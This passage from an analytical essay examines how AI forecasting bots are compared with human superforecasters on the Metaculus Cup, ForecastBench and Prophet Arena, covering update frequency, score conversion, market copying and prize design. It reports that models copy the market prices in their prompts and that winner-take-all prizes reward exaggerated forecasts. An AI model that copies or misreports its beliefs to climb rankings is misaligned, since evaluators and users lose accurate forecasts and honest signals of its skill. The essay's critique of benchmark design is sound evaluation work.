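| Every 25 days | 12 days | 0.030 | 0.156 |
| Never | 49.5 days | 0.124 | **0.250** |

The superforecasters in Mellers and colleagues' study beat untrained volunteers by about 0.1 on this scale at each stage of a question. Updating every day instead of every 25 days would improve the score by nearly a third as much. Systematically overreacting to minor news could cancel that improvement, but random variation in a model's answers wouldn't, because it worsens the expected score by the same small amount whether the model answers once or every day.

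A bot that updates often could therefore rank above people who judge questions somewhat better but look at them less often. Updating also takes little effort for a bot. De Neufville says Preseen's agent monitored Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travel, which few people would do for a place on a leaderboard.

Frequent participation alone can lift a forecaster high in the Cup's rankings. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own bots came 37th of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup. It was also 37th among the 51 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was a frequent participant, and the other 500 entrants all finished below it. Among those 51, it was in the bottom third. The same bot came 23rd of 539 in the fall 2025 Cup, and another of Metaculus' bots came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Again, everyone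 above them was a frequent participant.

This evidence concerns answering many questions rather than revising the answers. But a day without a forecast and an unanswered question both count as zero in a sum of time-averaged Peer scores, so a forecaster who is usually present has an advantage in either case.

The results of the Cup and FutureEval also fit the idea that updating helps. Bots came first and second in the summer Cup, which rewards updating, while professionals kept the top four places in FutureEval's summer ranking, which doesn't. But the two contests had different questions and entrants, and the professionals are a selected group whom most Cup entrants couldn't match. De Neufville himself calls the recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

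A fair test would be to enter two copies of the same bot in a Cup, one that updates daily and one that forecasts only when a question opens. Metaculus could also use forecasts it already has to compare time-averaged scores with spot scores taken soon after opening. If the bots' lead were smaller on the spot scores, much of it probably came from updating. That lead would still be useful to someone who consults a forecast throughout a question's lifetime, but less so to someone who needs good judgement on the first day.

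One Metaculus contest, the $7,500 Market Pulse tournament, tests updating in bots more directly. Bots must update their forecasts of numerical quantities throughout each question's lifetime, and they can win prizes, whereas in the Cup they can only win a place in the ranking.

### ForecastBench and the questions that have resolved

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers much longer lead times than either Metaculus contest. Half of the overall score comes from questions based on regular data, such as interest rates and temperatures, and half from questions taken from four public forecasting platforms. All the questions have yes-or-no answers.

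Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in how they compare with AI. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it objects that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and that these lean towards data-based questions and the shortest lead times. It adds that the benchmark doesn't test how well forecasters update their forecasts.

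The objection about lead times is sound whatever Good Judgment's motive. The superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, so by December 2026 their forecasts could have been tested at most about two and a half years ahead. A leaderboard that includes ten-year questions can't yet show how good anyone's ten-year forecasts are. If the benchmark scores long questions as soon as they resolve, those with early answers will also be overrepresented, which can favour forecasters who exaggerate the chance of an event (see the section on early resolution).

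In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no evidence of a difference between the AI system Cassi and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). This result updates Good Judgment's April claim that people were ahead. It doesn't address the objection about lead times, because two forecasters can perform equally well on the questions that have resolved but very differently on the rest.

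The comparison is also indirect. The superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions once, while current models answer new ones. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty. A good adjustment makes the averages comparable, but it can't show how the same superforecasters would have responded to this year's news.

Readers should be careful with changes in the published scores too. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, on which always answering 50% gets 50 and perfect foresight gets 100. Good Judgment's figures fit the formula

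100 × (1 − √B),

where B is the average Brier score. A score of 0.039 becomes 80.3, for example. The order of the forecasters stays the same because the conversion comes after averaging. If an organiser instead converted each forecast's score and then averaged, the result would be the naive rule from the first section, which rewards someone who believes 30% for reporting 0%.

*The Copier Line* points out that index values from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' difficulty-adjusted score hasn't changed since July 2024, but their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference value used for rescaling had risen.

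The section on market prices described ForecastBench as scoring open questions against current market prices, whereas Good Judgment describes it as scoring questions when they resolve. Readers need to know which rule produced a given market score, because copying the market price guarantees a perfect score only when forecasts are scored against that same price.

Some models copy the market forecasts they are shown. Good Judgment quotes the ForecastBench team's finding that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt. On 26 of 122 questions, it gave exactly the market's number. Copying is a sensible way to get an accurate forecast, but it reveals little about the model's own judgement. Copying is also hard to beat. *The Copier Line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably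 scored better.

### Prophet Arena's series of forecasts

Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on prediction markets, asks models to forecast the same event at several scheduled times. Each time, every model gets the same news summaries, market prices and trading volumes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 events containing 72,136 yes-or-no markets. It measures Brier scores, calibration and the profit that betting on the forecasts would have made.

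One study found that models took in information more slowly than markets as resolution approached. A final-report or late spot score would emphasize this weakness, while an equal-weight average would dilute it. The cause is unclear. The models could see the latest price, so those that fell behind may have given it too little weight. But a single search agent based on GPT-4o collected the news for all of them, so the search may have caused some of the delay. The models also dated from 2025 or earlier, and the bots in FutureEval have improved a great deal since then.

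The choice of forecasts could also distort the scores. Yang and colleagues used only events that had resolved before 11 October 2025, which favours high forecasts on questions that can resolve early only as Yes. They also removed forecasts made too close to resolution. If they counted back from the actual resolution, they would have removed a forecast made the day before a sudden resignation but kept a similar one made before an uneventful day, which would favour low forecasts. Selecting events and removing late forecasts by the scheduled close instead would avoid both problems.

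Prophet Arena's records are still more useful for judging conduct over time than a single score per question. An auditor could run the revision and calibration checks described earlier equally well on these records or on the timestamped forecasts from the Metaculus Cup. Good results would show that a model's forecasts are consistent when it has no particular reason to mislead. They wouldn't show how it behaves when someone gains from a false forecast, because none of these contests gives entrants a known outside motive and measures how they respond.

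### When finishing first is the prize

Contests can themselves give entrants a reason to misreport their beliefs. In the first section's example, an entrant who believes 80% has a better chance of winning by reporting 95%, because only the top scorer gets a prize. Having many entrants makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 honest entrants all forecast 80% on every question, and 80% is right. A newcomer who copies them but says 85% on one question has an 80% chance of finishing first alone, because that happens if the answer is Yes. An honest newcomer would share first place with everyone else.

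Real entrants differ in skill, but often by too little to determine their ranking. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the top ten bots had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, so Metaculus couldn't clearly separate them. A bot maker who expects to be in such a group and cares only about winning should therefore make somewhat riskier forecasts.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues propose holding a lottery on each question instead. With n entrants and scores between 0 and 1 (such as 1 minus the Brier score), each entrant receives the question's single point with a probability of

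(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

The entrant with the most points at the end wins the prize. A better score raises an entrant's chance of winning the point and lowers every rival's chance equally, so nobody can gain by targeting a particular rival. In the two-person example, where the rival says 90%, an entrant who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning the point by saying 80% and a 49.4% chance by saying 95%. The honest report is best as long as the questions are independent.

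The lottery also adds a lot of luck. Suppose two people forecast 100 independent questions, each with a true chance of 30%, and one always says 30% while the other always says 60%. The first wins the lottery-based contest about 82% of the time, but adding up the Brier scores would identify them as the better forecaster more than 99.9% of the time. The problem is severe in a large field. The spring tournament had 297 scored questions and 173 bots, so a lottery would have given the average bot fewer than two points. A bot whose Brier score was 0.1 better than the others' average would have won only about 10% more points on average. The method suits a final between a few forecasters who have answered many questions, but not an open contest.

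As a compromise, Metaculus bases its tournament prizes on the square of a forecaster's summed Peer scores. An entrant can earn money without coming first, and no lottery adds noise. The prizes still distort reports, by an amount that depends on how many points the forecaster already has. Suppose one question is left, a forecaster believes the probability is 80%, and all the rivals report 70%. The table shows the report that maximizes the forecaster's expected squared total, counting a negative total as zero.

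| Points from other questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 5,400 | 80.2% |
| 1,000 | 81% |
| 200 | **99.9%** |

The spring FutureEval winner had 5,442 points, and a forecaster with that many has almost no reason to exaggerate. A forecaster with 200 points does best by gambling, because a large loss can't reduce the prize below zero. So Metaculus can reasonably call the method essentially proper for entrants who expect a high total, but not for those who expect one near zero. In the field of 1,000 identical forecasters, every honest total would be zero, and the newcomer who said 85% on one question would take the entire pool if the answer was Yes.

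Squared prizes also can't remove the distortion for entrants who don't compete for the money. Bots aren't eligible for prizes in the Metaculus Cup, so a company that enters one probably benefits mainly from the publicity of placing high. Alexander cites the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. A start-up gets much more publicity if its bot comes first than if it comes tenth with nearly the same score. Metaculus could reduce the incentive to aim for first place by grouping forecasters whose scores it can't reliably distinguish, instead of ranking them individually.
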